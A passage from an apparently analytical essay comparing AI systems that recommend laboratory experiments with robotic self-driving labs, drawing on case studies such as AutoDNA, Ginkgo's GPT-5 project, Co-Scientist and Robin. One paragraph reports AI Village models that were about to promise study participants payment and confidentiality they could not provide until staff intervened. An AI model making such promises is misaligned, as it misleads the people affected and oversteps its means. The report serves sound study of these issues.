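where I is mutual information, the quantity behind expected information gain. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that no summary or analysis of an observation can carry more information about θ than the observation did. Someone who already has y learns nothing more about θ from z, so having both is worth exactly as much as having y. Having both must also be worth at least as much as having z alone.

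The brewery's 4 a.m. temperature reading provided about 0.53 bits of information. If the brewer mixes up "low" and "high" one time in ten, the report provides only about 0.32 bits, a loss of 40%. If the brewer always writes "normal", the report provides no information.

A short report can also be enough, depending on which hypotheses the AI is considering. If it only needs to tell a cold tank from weak yeast, hearing that the temperature was "low" may be as useful as seeing a full night of readings. But those readings might show a sudden drop at 2 a.m. that points to a broken thermostat, which nobody had considered. The brewer may not know which hypotheses the AI will consider next, and so may not know whether a summary is enough.

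The inequality no longer limits the report if the brewer adds other knowledge. Suppose the cooling pump rattles with probability 0.8 if the tank is cold and 0.2 if the yeast is weak, and that for a given cause, the rattling is independent of the thermometer reading. A report of both the temperature and the pump provides about 0.64 bits, compared with 0.53 from the thermometer alone. A brewer who mixes up one temperature reading in ten but also mentions the pump still provides about 0.49 bits in total. An agent connected only to the thermometer therefore has almost no advantage over this brewer.

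### Describing a fault to someone elsewhere

The people who understand a factory machine often work away from it. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied 27 problems with two new machines for assembling circuit boards. Users in the factories noticed the faults, and engineers based at laboratories two to three hours' drive away had to diagnose them. The engineers could grasp the problem without seeing anything for themselves in only two cases.

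One machine kept placing components slightly out of position. After talking to the users by phone, the engineer thought they must be programming it wrongly, but they assured him they were following the instructions. When he visited, he immediately saw that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users could easily have checked the screws, but he had no reason to ask about them, and the users didn't know enough about the machine's design to connect the screws with the fault. An oracle can have the same problem, because it can't rate the usefulness of a check it hasn't thought of.

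In a less discouraging case, an engineer moved between laboratory and factory seven times before she traced a fault to a worn coupling inside the machine. She already knew how to take the machine apart, but she needed several rounds of tests before she suspected the coupling. A recommending oracle could have suggested the same tests one by one.

Better reporting would not have prevented most of the 22 problems that surprised both users and designers in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995). The factory had information that the designers lacked in only five cases. In one, a machine's vision system worked with green circuit boards but sometimes failed with light yellow ones. Factory staff knew that the colors varied, but they had sent only green samples and nobody had asked about other colors.

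In ten other cases, the designers already had the information but didn't see why it mattered. For example, they knew that the factory would put components on small mounds of solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their own tests, so they didn't discover that components could slide off the mounds. In the remaining seven cases, the information arose only after the machine was in use. Fuller reports during the design stage could therefore have helped with only five of the 22 problems. Most of the others called for a realistic test, which an oracle can recommend.

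Both studies cover the same two machines at one company and rely largely on people's memories. The engineers had telephones and e-mail but no live video.

### Where problem-solving moves

In *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The cost therefore depends on the recipient as well as the information. It can be substantial even between willing partners. He cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which passing on the know-how took 19% of total project costs on average, and 59% in the most expensive case.

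According to von Hippel, problem-solving tends to move to wherever the "sticky" information is, meaning information that is hard to transfer. If two places each hold some of it, the work goes back and forth. A Danish bakery, for example, sent a British retailer five versions of a frozen cake over three months, adjusting the recipe after each round of comments. When going back and forth costs too much, people may divide the problem into parts that each need information from only one place. They may also pay to make some of the information easier to transfer. Chip manufacturers did both when they gave customers design software that took account of the factory's limits. Customers could then design and simulate their own circuits without sending prototypes back and forth.

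These are selected examples, not a systematic test, but they suggest how people might work with an oracle. If a technician's knowledge of the laboratory is hard to pass on, the technician may take over the choice of experiments and use the AI only for background. Or the AI might choose which genes to test and leave the technician to decide how to test them.

Going back and forth takes less effort than moving all the information to one place if the messages are easier to transfer than the knowledge behind them. An artist can order an exact shade of green without explaining the painting, and the manufacturer can supply it without explaining the chemistry. A request for a temperature reading and the number that comes back are just as easy to transfer. The instruction "Wait until the cells look healthy" is much harder to convey to someone who has never seen healthy cells.

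### The laser that nobody could build from articles

Judging whether cells look healthy can require tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people haven't put into words and perhaps can't. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1958 that skilled people follow rules they don't know they are following. For instance, swimmers stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely, though most are probably unaware of it. Polanyi thought people can pass on a skill only by example if nobody can specify it in detail. If so, a technician who has only an oracle's written instructions won't be able to do some experiments.

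In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser, spread from a Canadian defence laboratory to seven laboratories in Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or transfers of staff. Attempts often failed even after a visit, and one group gave up on what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser.

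In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled one hidden difficulty with the laser's wiring. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. The lead's inductance, or opposition to changes in current, prevented the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

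Written instructions could also make the job seem harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But a third shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, a fourth used aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

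Some of what the articles left out was not tacit. The length of a lead, for example, is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. A member of the original laboratory told Collins that published articles always showed that the work had been done but never enabled anyone else to do it. Collins also accepted that someone might eventually build the laser from publications alone. An oracle, unlike an article, can answer follow-up questions, but its answers may still leave out the lead if its information comes from the same articles.

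Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguishes five reasons why a visit can succeed where a document fails:

- The experts may be keeping something back, or a journal may not have room for it.
- The two sides may be paying attention to different variables.
- Some things have to be pointed out or felt.
- The experts may be doing something important without realising it.
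- Nobody may understand how people perform the skill, as with speaking a native language.

His example is the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after something sets it ringing. Physicists in Moscow had reported very long times for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory could match them until 1999. That year, a team in Glasgow succeeded during a second week of work alongside a visitor from Moscow. An earlier exchange of visits had produced no successful measurement, but it had convinced the Glasgow team that the Russian results were genuine, so they kept trying. Technicians may need similar trust in an oracle that recommends a difficult measurement, because after several failures they might otherwise conclude that the measurement is impossible.

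### Novices with language models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of how much language models help people who lack laboratory skills. From June to August 2025, 153 novices had access to a biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

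On the main outcome, four people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

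So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access may have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

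The language models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further, even though they didn't clearly help them finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

In the trial, access to a capable adviser did not turn novices into reliable experimenters within eight weeks, but a lack of tacit knowledge only partly explains this. On one core task, the models often recommended the wrong materials and gave incorrect genetic sequences. Their users requested materials sooner but were about as likely as the internet group to request the right ones. An expert technician or a robot following that advice would also have failed. More than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor.

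The trial also didn't measure how much is lost when an expert carries out an AI's recommendations, and experts can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. The participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for only the last two weeks, so the results are a poor guide to what 2026 models could do. Because both groups could watch videos and read websites, the trial measured how much language models help people who already have internet access, not how well people can work from written guidance alone.

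### Instructions for robots and plans without resources

Instructions still need to be translated when a robot replaces the technician. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, uses a robot called Big Kahuna to mix, heat, stir and filter samples. According to the science news site AZoM, preparing an experiment for it can take weeks of discussion between a scientist who knows the experiment and an engineer who knows the robot. A human technician can often make sense of "warm it gently", but a robot needs a temperature and a time.

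PNNL built an AI system called AutoLabs to do this translation. Researchers described five experiments of increasing complexity, and AutoLabs turned each into steps for the robot. The lead researcher said every translation succeeded, which is encouraging, though five experiments are a small test. If such systems prove reliable, robots will lose much of this disadvantage. The same translations could also give human technicians clearer instructions.

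People also know what resources are available. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how several 2025 models tried to run a psychology experiment in the AI Village, a project that gives models their own computers, internet access and a group chat. The models planned an in-person study with 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, although they had no bodies to run it and no money to fund it. Tekofsky considered the design good, but it would have had fewer than two people per condition unless each participant took part in several.

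The project's staff intervened because the models were about to promise participants money and confidentiality that they couldn't provide. The staff suggested a simpler design and reminded the models that they could recruit by e-mail and on Twitter. The models then recruited 39 people but left out the experimental condition, so the study had nothing to compare. Although the models could act for themselves, they still needed someone to tell them what was feasible. A technician relaying recommendations from an oracle would probably have rejected the first plan immediately. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they will still need information about what a laboratory has.

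### Raw data, video, logs and protocols

People can reduce the losses by sending the AI fuller records and getting more precise instructions from it. The factory and laser cases suggest what each remedy would restore, although neither case is a controlled test.

| Remedy | What it can restore | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Details lost through summarising or copying errors | Anything the instruments didn't measure |
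| Video | Visible details that nobody thought to mention | Smell, touch and hidden parts |
| Instrument logs | Settings, times and the order of steps | Anything done away from the instrument |
| Structured protocols | Exact quantities, tolerances and checks | Skills that nobody can describe |

The simplest remedy is to send the raw data. Sending the thermometer's own file would prevent the brewer's copying errors and restore the full 0.53 bits. It would also prevent mixed-up rows, which eliminated a language model's gain from feedback when Owkin's researchers simulated them. But the engineer could not have learned from a file of component positions that the screws were loose.

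Video might have shown him, because the screws were in plain sight. It might also have shown someone building a laser how close the capacitor was to the electrode. But the viewer has to know enough to find a detail surprising, and a camera outside the machine would not have shown the worn coupling. Video can also help people understand instructions. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The benefit of sending still images to the models was less clear, because participants who uploaded more of them were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. That is weak evidence about live video, because novices chose what to photograph.

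Instrument logs can record things a person did without realising they mattered, such as waiting too long between two steps. Tyre and von Hippel found that engineers often visited the factory to use diagnostic software built into the machines, and logs might have made some of those visits unnecessary.

Structured protocols improve the instructions people receive, but even detailed instructions can leave questions. One unusually detailed article on the TEA laser included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, yet readers at an American university still began by phoning its authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. An oracle could take such questions at any hour. But if it knew about the laser only from the article, it couldn't say whether a looser tolerance would work, and someone would have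 to try it.

These remedies take time and money, and von Hippel points out that the incentive to make information easier to transfer grows with the number of expected transfers. A technician might spend a day describing the laboratory's equipment if the AI will use the description for a hundred experiments, but a phone call may be enough for a single one. A laboratory that expects many rounds might give the AI direct, read-only access to its instruments and cameras. The technician would still carry out the experiments but would not have to report the results.

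## What self-driving laboratories gain over people running the same experiments

An AI that can read a laboratory's instruments still needs someone to do the pipetting. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them with little human work. Such a laboratory is an agent, so comparing it with an oracle should show how much the oracle loses by relying on people to run its experiments. The comparison is hard to make because a laboratory that installs such a system usually changes how it chooses experiments at the same time.

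### From a plan to a robot's movements

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces these systems back to Adam, a robot designed in 2004. Adam proposed hypotheses about the genes behind yeast metabolism and tested them itself. Its developers reported its discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed them. Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs and used machine learning to decide which compounds to pursue, whereas earlier robots had tested them all.

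The basic cycle has changed little since, judging by the steps listed in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The laboratory still repeatedly chooses experiments, runs them, observes the results and updates, but software has to translate the planner's choices into a protocol that robots and measuring instruments can follow. A recommending oracle also chooses experiments and updates on the results, so it differs only in how the experiments are run and observed.

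Translation is the least obvious step. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does it for experiments on DNA and RNA. AutoDNA divides the work among six language-model roles. One reads the instruments' manuals and turns each function into a short command with a plain-language description. A machine that heats samples, for example, gets one command to set the temperature and another to start.

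Given these commands, the model wrote working code for a test that detects a particular genetic sequence, whereas without them it could write only an outline that no machine could run. It also added a step that the plan hadn't mentioned, closing the tubes before heating them to prevent evaporation. An experienced technician would probably have done this without being told. The first version of the code left out a transfer of liquid, so the robots would have heated and measured empty wells, but the model found and corrected the mistake.

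### Separating choice from execution

People or an AI can choose the experiments, and people or robots can run them, which gives four combinations.

| | People run the experiments | Robots run the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People choose them | Ordinary laboratory | Automated laboratory |
| An AI chooses them | Recommending oracle | Self-driving laboratory |

The difference between the two systems in the bottom row is what an oracle loses by not running experiments itself. Comparing an ordinary laboratory with a self-driving one does not isolate this loss, because the self-driving laboratory also benefits from better choices of experiment.

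Let n be the number of experiments needed to reach a goal and t the average time per experiment. The total time is n × t, so a self-driving laboratory is faster than an ordinary one by a factor of

(n_people / n_AI) × (t_people / t_robots).

Suppose the AI needs a sixth as many experiments and the robots take half as long over each. The self-driving laboratory is then twelve times as fast, while an oracle with the same planner and human technicians is six times as fast. The robots therefore make the work only twice as fast, though the headline figure for them would be twelve.

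### How many experiments better choices save

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured the benefit of letting software choose experiments in materials science and chemistry. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the software needs. The median was 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100. Because the factor counts experiments rather than hours, it measures the benefit of choosing experiments better. An AI that only recommends experiments could in principle provide all of this benefit.

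Most of the studies measured acceleration against random choice. Suppose a laboratory wants one of the best 1% of possible recipes. If it chose at random, it would need 69 attempts for an even chance of finding one, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With software that had an acceleration factor of six, it would need about twelve attempts, which a technician could easily run.

Few chemists choose experiments at random, however. Of the 33 acceleration factors the review lists, only two involve people, and both are 1.3. One comes from a study in which experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software took ten. The other compares people with random search.

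The review also covers a larger contest, in which Shields and colleagues had 50 expert chemists compete with an optimiser to improve the yield of a reaction. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher on average, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. Both sides received their results from existing data, so the contest tested only their choice of experiments. It suggests that a laboratory might do best to let a chemist pick the first few experiments and then follow the software.

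The acceleration factors are less reliable than they look. According to the review, only seven of the 33 come from new physical experiments, and most of the others come from replaying old data. The factor also depends on the target chosen. In one search for tougher mechanical structures, it is 18 if the target is the best result from the reference method and 56 if the target is the best result from the software.

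Adesiji and colleagues also measured how much better the software's best result was than the best from random choice after the same number of experiments. This advantage typically peaked at 10–20 experiments per adjustable setting, then shrank because random choice eventually covers most of the possibilities. For a recipe with four settings, the peak would come at 40–80 experiments, which people can run by hand in many fields. In those fields, an oracle could get much of the benefit without robots.

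*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, describes a 2021 project in which a company's planning software sent requests to robots in a government laboratory. The project improved an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations. The software could have sent the same requests to technicians.

But the quality of execution can affect how many experiments the planner needs. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements, so a technician whose results vary twice as much as a robot's has to repeat each experiment four times as often to get an equally precise average. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed when the best settings lay in a narrow peak.

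### Thirty thousand mixtures in six rounds

In the largest of the recent projects, GPT-5 and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks searched for a cheaper way to make proteins in cell extract, the liquid left after breaking open bacteria (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and each plate held up to 78 of them in four copies. The robots mixed and incubated them, then measured how much of a fluorescent protein each produced. People made several changes during the project.

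| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions to make results more consistent |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the extract and DNA; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools, more data and a paper on the record recipe |
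| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Changed how they ranked GPT-5's designs |

(The rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures, but the paper gives the total as 29,527.)

The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

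It is less clear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices. The new mixture costs about $390 less per litre than the record recipe, and I calculate roughly from the paper's figures that about $330 of that comes from using less extract and DNA. The robots added the same reduced amounts of extract and DNA to every mixture, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen this part of the saving. The rest of the fall in cost per gram comes from higher protein output, which may be partly due to the better extract and DNA that people introduced before round 4. Smith and colleagues compared the result with a published recipe, not with mixtures chosen at random or by chemists, so the project can't separate GPT-5's contribution from these other causes.

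OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove it. But the laboratory in this project completed six rounds in six months. By the speed-up formula, a person who took a day to relay each round would have made the project only about 3% longer.

The robots helped mainly by making each round larger. If a technician could prepare one reaction a minute, preparing 29,527 mixtures in four copies would take about 1,970 hours, or six months of full-time work for two people. At a more realistic five minutes per reaction, it would take ten people six months. Smith and colleagues believe the project needed an autonomous laboratory to reach this speed and scale. That seems right for most research groups, but nobody knows whether a careful search needed so many mixtures.

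People still wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the extract, and loaded and unloaded supplies. They also re-tested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction and yields are higher. The headline cost of $422 comes from tubes of this kind.

The robots were also inconsistent at first. Early in round 1, results for identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40%. After people diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solids, the typical variation fell to 17%. Without that improvement, the laboratory would have needed about five and a half times as many copies of each mixture for the same precision. Incubation times remained uneven, because plates meant to incubate for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

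Software checked each design before the robots ran it, and only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only glucose and ribose. A technician would probably have questioned that plate, but reviewing all 480 designs to save two plates would be a poor use of time when a wasted plate costs little.

### AutoDNA and the Chalmers yeast system

AutoDNA had more freedom than GPT-5 because it could change the procedure as well as the recipe. In one task, it tried to improve a method that uses an enzyme to build DNA one letter at a time. It first compared two washing solutions and kept the better one. It then added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients, which increased the yield to over 98%. When it tried shorter reactions, the yield fell, so it stopped.

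A later analysis put the average yield at 97.7% per letter, close to what human researchers had published, but this comparison doesn't show how long those researchers took or how many experiments they ran. Wu and colleagues report that AutoDNA cut the time for this search from 1,435 minutes to 399, a factor of 3.6. However, the slower time is for the same robots running procedures one after another. The speed-up therefore measures the benefit of better scheduling, and a well-organised technician can also run two procedures side by side. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) gives a speed-up of 3.2 times for the later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in November 2026.

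Wu and colleagues come closer to comparing people with robots. People and AutoDNA tested identical samples for a genetic sequence, and their readings were statistically equivalent and led to the same diagnoses. The robots were therefore no more accurate than people on this simple three-step procedure. A fuller comparison would run the same planner through a whole search twice, once with technicians doing the experiments and once with robots. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues report such a comparison.

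Robots have a clearer advantage in long procedures. AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back in 162.9 hours, using 25 instruments and 9,365 steps, while people only topped up the chemicals. That is about one step a minute, day and night, for nearly a week. A technician working at the same pace for 40 hours a week would need about four weeks. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that the published version took 11,382 steps and recovered the data without error, and that people still restock supplies and maintain the machines.

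A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden shows how much a laboratory can do while people still handle some of the steps between hypothesis and result. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how the system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns and combined these with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. Researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids, and robots tested how each affected yeast under chemical stress. People carried the sample plates between workstations and replenished supplies.

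Some predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and an experiment with glutamate and formic acid did not support the mechanism the system had proposed. The researchers fed the new measurements back in, and the system ranked other compounds that might explain resistance to the acid. Its next candidate was aminoadipate, which improved growth by about 7% for each added millimole per litre. This was apparently the first evidence that aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid.

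The discovery took one failed prediction, a new analysis and a follow-up experiment. It required adapting to results but not working quickly, so an oracle recommending experiments to a well-equipped laboratory could probably have made it. The system's database also saved work. When the system proposed that proline might protect yeast from formic acid, it found that an earlier experiment had used proline as a control and already contradicted the idea. An oracle could do this just as well if people sent it complete records. Robots would matter more if the researchers wanted to test all 1,933 hypotheses.

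### Breakdowns, narrow procedures and cost

Robots can work through the night, but often only if someone is available to fix problems. At the A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop the work. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

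Small fault rates matter in long procedures. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that stops the work, a procedure with 9,365 steps would finish without interruption only 39% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, it would almost never do so. The delay from each fault depends on how quickly people respond. A laboratory that stops after every 24 hours of work and waits eight hours for help runs 75% of the time. If someone can fix the fault remotely in half an hour, it runs 98% of the time.

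Sisson reports that the A-Lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no details of the comparison. Working around the clock instead of 40 hours a week accounts for a factor of about four. Samples need the same time in the oven whether a robot or a person loads them, so most of the remaining factor of 24 presumably comes from handling many samples at once, spending less time on preparation or choosing better experiments. An oracle could achieve some of these gains too, especially if its technicians load many samples into the oven together.

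Self-driving laboratories also handle a narrower range of procedures than people do. GPT-5 could vary the mixtures only within limits that Ginkgo's staff had set. AutoDNA can't do experiments that its instruments don't support, whereas a technician can borrow an instrument from the next room or change the wiring. Even at the A-Lab, the team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button.

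Whether robots save money depends on what they cost and how many reactions they run. Smith and colleagues argue that supplies, not staff, make up most of the costs of autonomous laboratories, but their cost per gram includes only what goes into the reaction, not the robots. Suppose, to invent an example, that robots cost $1 million more than equipment for manual work and save $10 of labour per reaction, so that they recover the extra cost after 100,000 reactions. Under these assumptions, the Ginkgo project, which ran about 118,000 reactions, would just have covered that cost, but a laboratory that runs four assays a month never would. Sharing robots among many users makes them more affordable, but it also creates queues like the one that left some of Ginkgo's plates in the incubator for too long.

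### The A-Lab's disputed materials

A self-driving laboratory can run an experiment correctly and still misinterpret the result. In 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that its system had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction to the paper followed. Sisson concludes that people still have to verify and interpret what such laboratories produce.

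Faster execution can make this problem worse. Suppose a laboratory attempts 100 new materials and succeeds with ten. Its analysis software recognises all ten but wrongly reports success for 10% of the other 90. The laboratory therefore announces 19 new materials, nine of them by mistake. If an expert needs an hour to check each claim, checking all 19 takes about half a working week. A laboratory that works 100 times as fast would produce 1,900 claims in the same period, including 900 mistakes, and checking them would take one expert almost a year.

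An oracle that used the same analysis software would make mistakes at the same rate, but an expert would have time to correct them before the next round. The planner learns from its results, so if it counts those nine failures as successes, it will recommend more experiments like them. The language model in Owkin's gene study similarly pursued the wrong families of genes when researchers shuffled its results.

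## AI systems that propose hypotheses for scientists to test

Several AI systems already propose experiments and leave the bench work to people. In the simplest case, the AI is a chatbot. The University of Cambridge describes a project in which GPT-4 acted almost purely as a recommender, choosing drugs to test with guidance from experts' prompts and experimental results.

Two larger systems appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Both search the scientific literature on their own, and Robin also analyses laboratory data by writing and running its own code. Their developers call them agents, which is accurate for their work on a computer, but they can only recommend laboratory experiments for people to run.

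### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. A language model in one role reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, in another criticises them, and in a third compares them in pairs, sometimes by staging a debate. Each comparison changes the two hypotheses' Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. The system then combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, adds the new versions to the comparisons and repeats the process.

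A language model judges this tournament, so a high rating means that the model favored a hypothesis over others in debate. The tournament includes no new experimental results until a person runs a test.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which Co-Scientist arrived at the same hypothesis as human researchers. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's unpublished finding that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. The company suggests that the idea could have saved the team years. It would not have saved the whole decade, because the team spent much of that time proving the hypothesis and would still have had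 to find out which of the five explanations was right.

### Three leukaemia drugs out of five

Co-Scientist's developers also asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts assessed its proposals and selected the most promising, and laboratory tests then found activity against the cancer in three of the five drugs tested, according to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), from the American Association for Cancer Research. (AACR describes a panel of 30 experts, but thirty appears to be the number of hypotheses they assessed.)

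The tests measured the drugs' effects on leukaemia cells in a dish. AACR mentions no comparison with drugs picked by unaided experts or at random, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often a plausible drug passes such a test. The chance of at least three successes in five is about 6% if one in five plausible drugs would pass, but about 32%, making the result unremarkable, if two in five would.

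Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment after passing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such evidence supports only the modest claim that the system generated candidates with "in vitro support in expert-guided settings".

A second project did include a comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for drugs to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. He picked two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck.

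### Robin's three returns of data

Robin handles more of the research cycle, because it receives the results and uses them to propose more experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that a laboratory could study. It ranked them and chose to focus on helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. A language model compared 300 randomly chosen pairs of these drugs, and a statistical model ranked the drugs from the results.

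The researchers tested the top five drugs. One of these, Y-27632, made the cells take in more material. Robin analysed the data and recommended measuring which genes the drug had switched on or off. The researchers ran that experiment, and Robin's analysis found that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells had become three times as active. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment in the same class as Y-27632. Robin therefore received experimental data three times, twice from drug tests and once from the gene experiment.

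The second set seems to have benefited from the first, since success with one drug led to a better one of the same class. However, Robin might have proposed ripasudil even without seeing the first results. Ghareeb and colleagues did not test this by requesting a second set with those results withheld, a check that Owkin's researchers did run in their gene study.

The evidence that ripasudil is better than Y-27632 is also weak. The researchers used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug, so they tested ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would require other doses and longer exposure. The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain too. Robin calculated that the drug increased uptake 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an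 increase, but a planner that relied on the larger figure might abandon other classes of drug too early.

The researchers also changed the experiment. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which they clear away in the body. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. This was a sensible substitution, but it makes the test a less direct guide to what happens in an eye.

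The later version, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026), adds validation in human retinal stem cells, which are closer to the cells in a patient. The published abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), also reports that a second drug, KL001, worked in vitro. It calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" new treatment candidates in such a loop, a generous description given that people did all the laboratory work.

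Robin needed little freedom to choose its own actions on a computer. Its developers first built it as an agent that decided which tool to call next, but it almost always called the tools in the same order. They replaced this decision-making with a fixed sequence of steps, which was more stable and easier to use.

### The Virtual Lab and Kosmos

In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, language models hold research meetings on an agenda set by a human researcher. One model plays the principal investigator, others play specialists such as an immunologist, and a critic looks for mistakes. The models chose to modify existing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, so that they would bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They also designed a procedure for scoring the modifications with protein-modelling software.

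People made and tested the 92 designs selected by score. Two bound better to recent variants and still bound to the original virus. Because the laboratory work came at the end, the models could not learn from the 90 designs that fell short.

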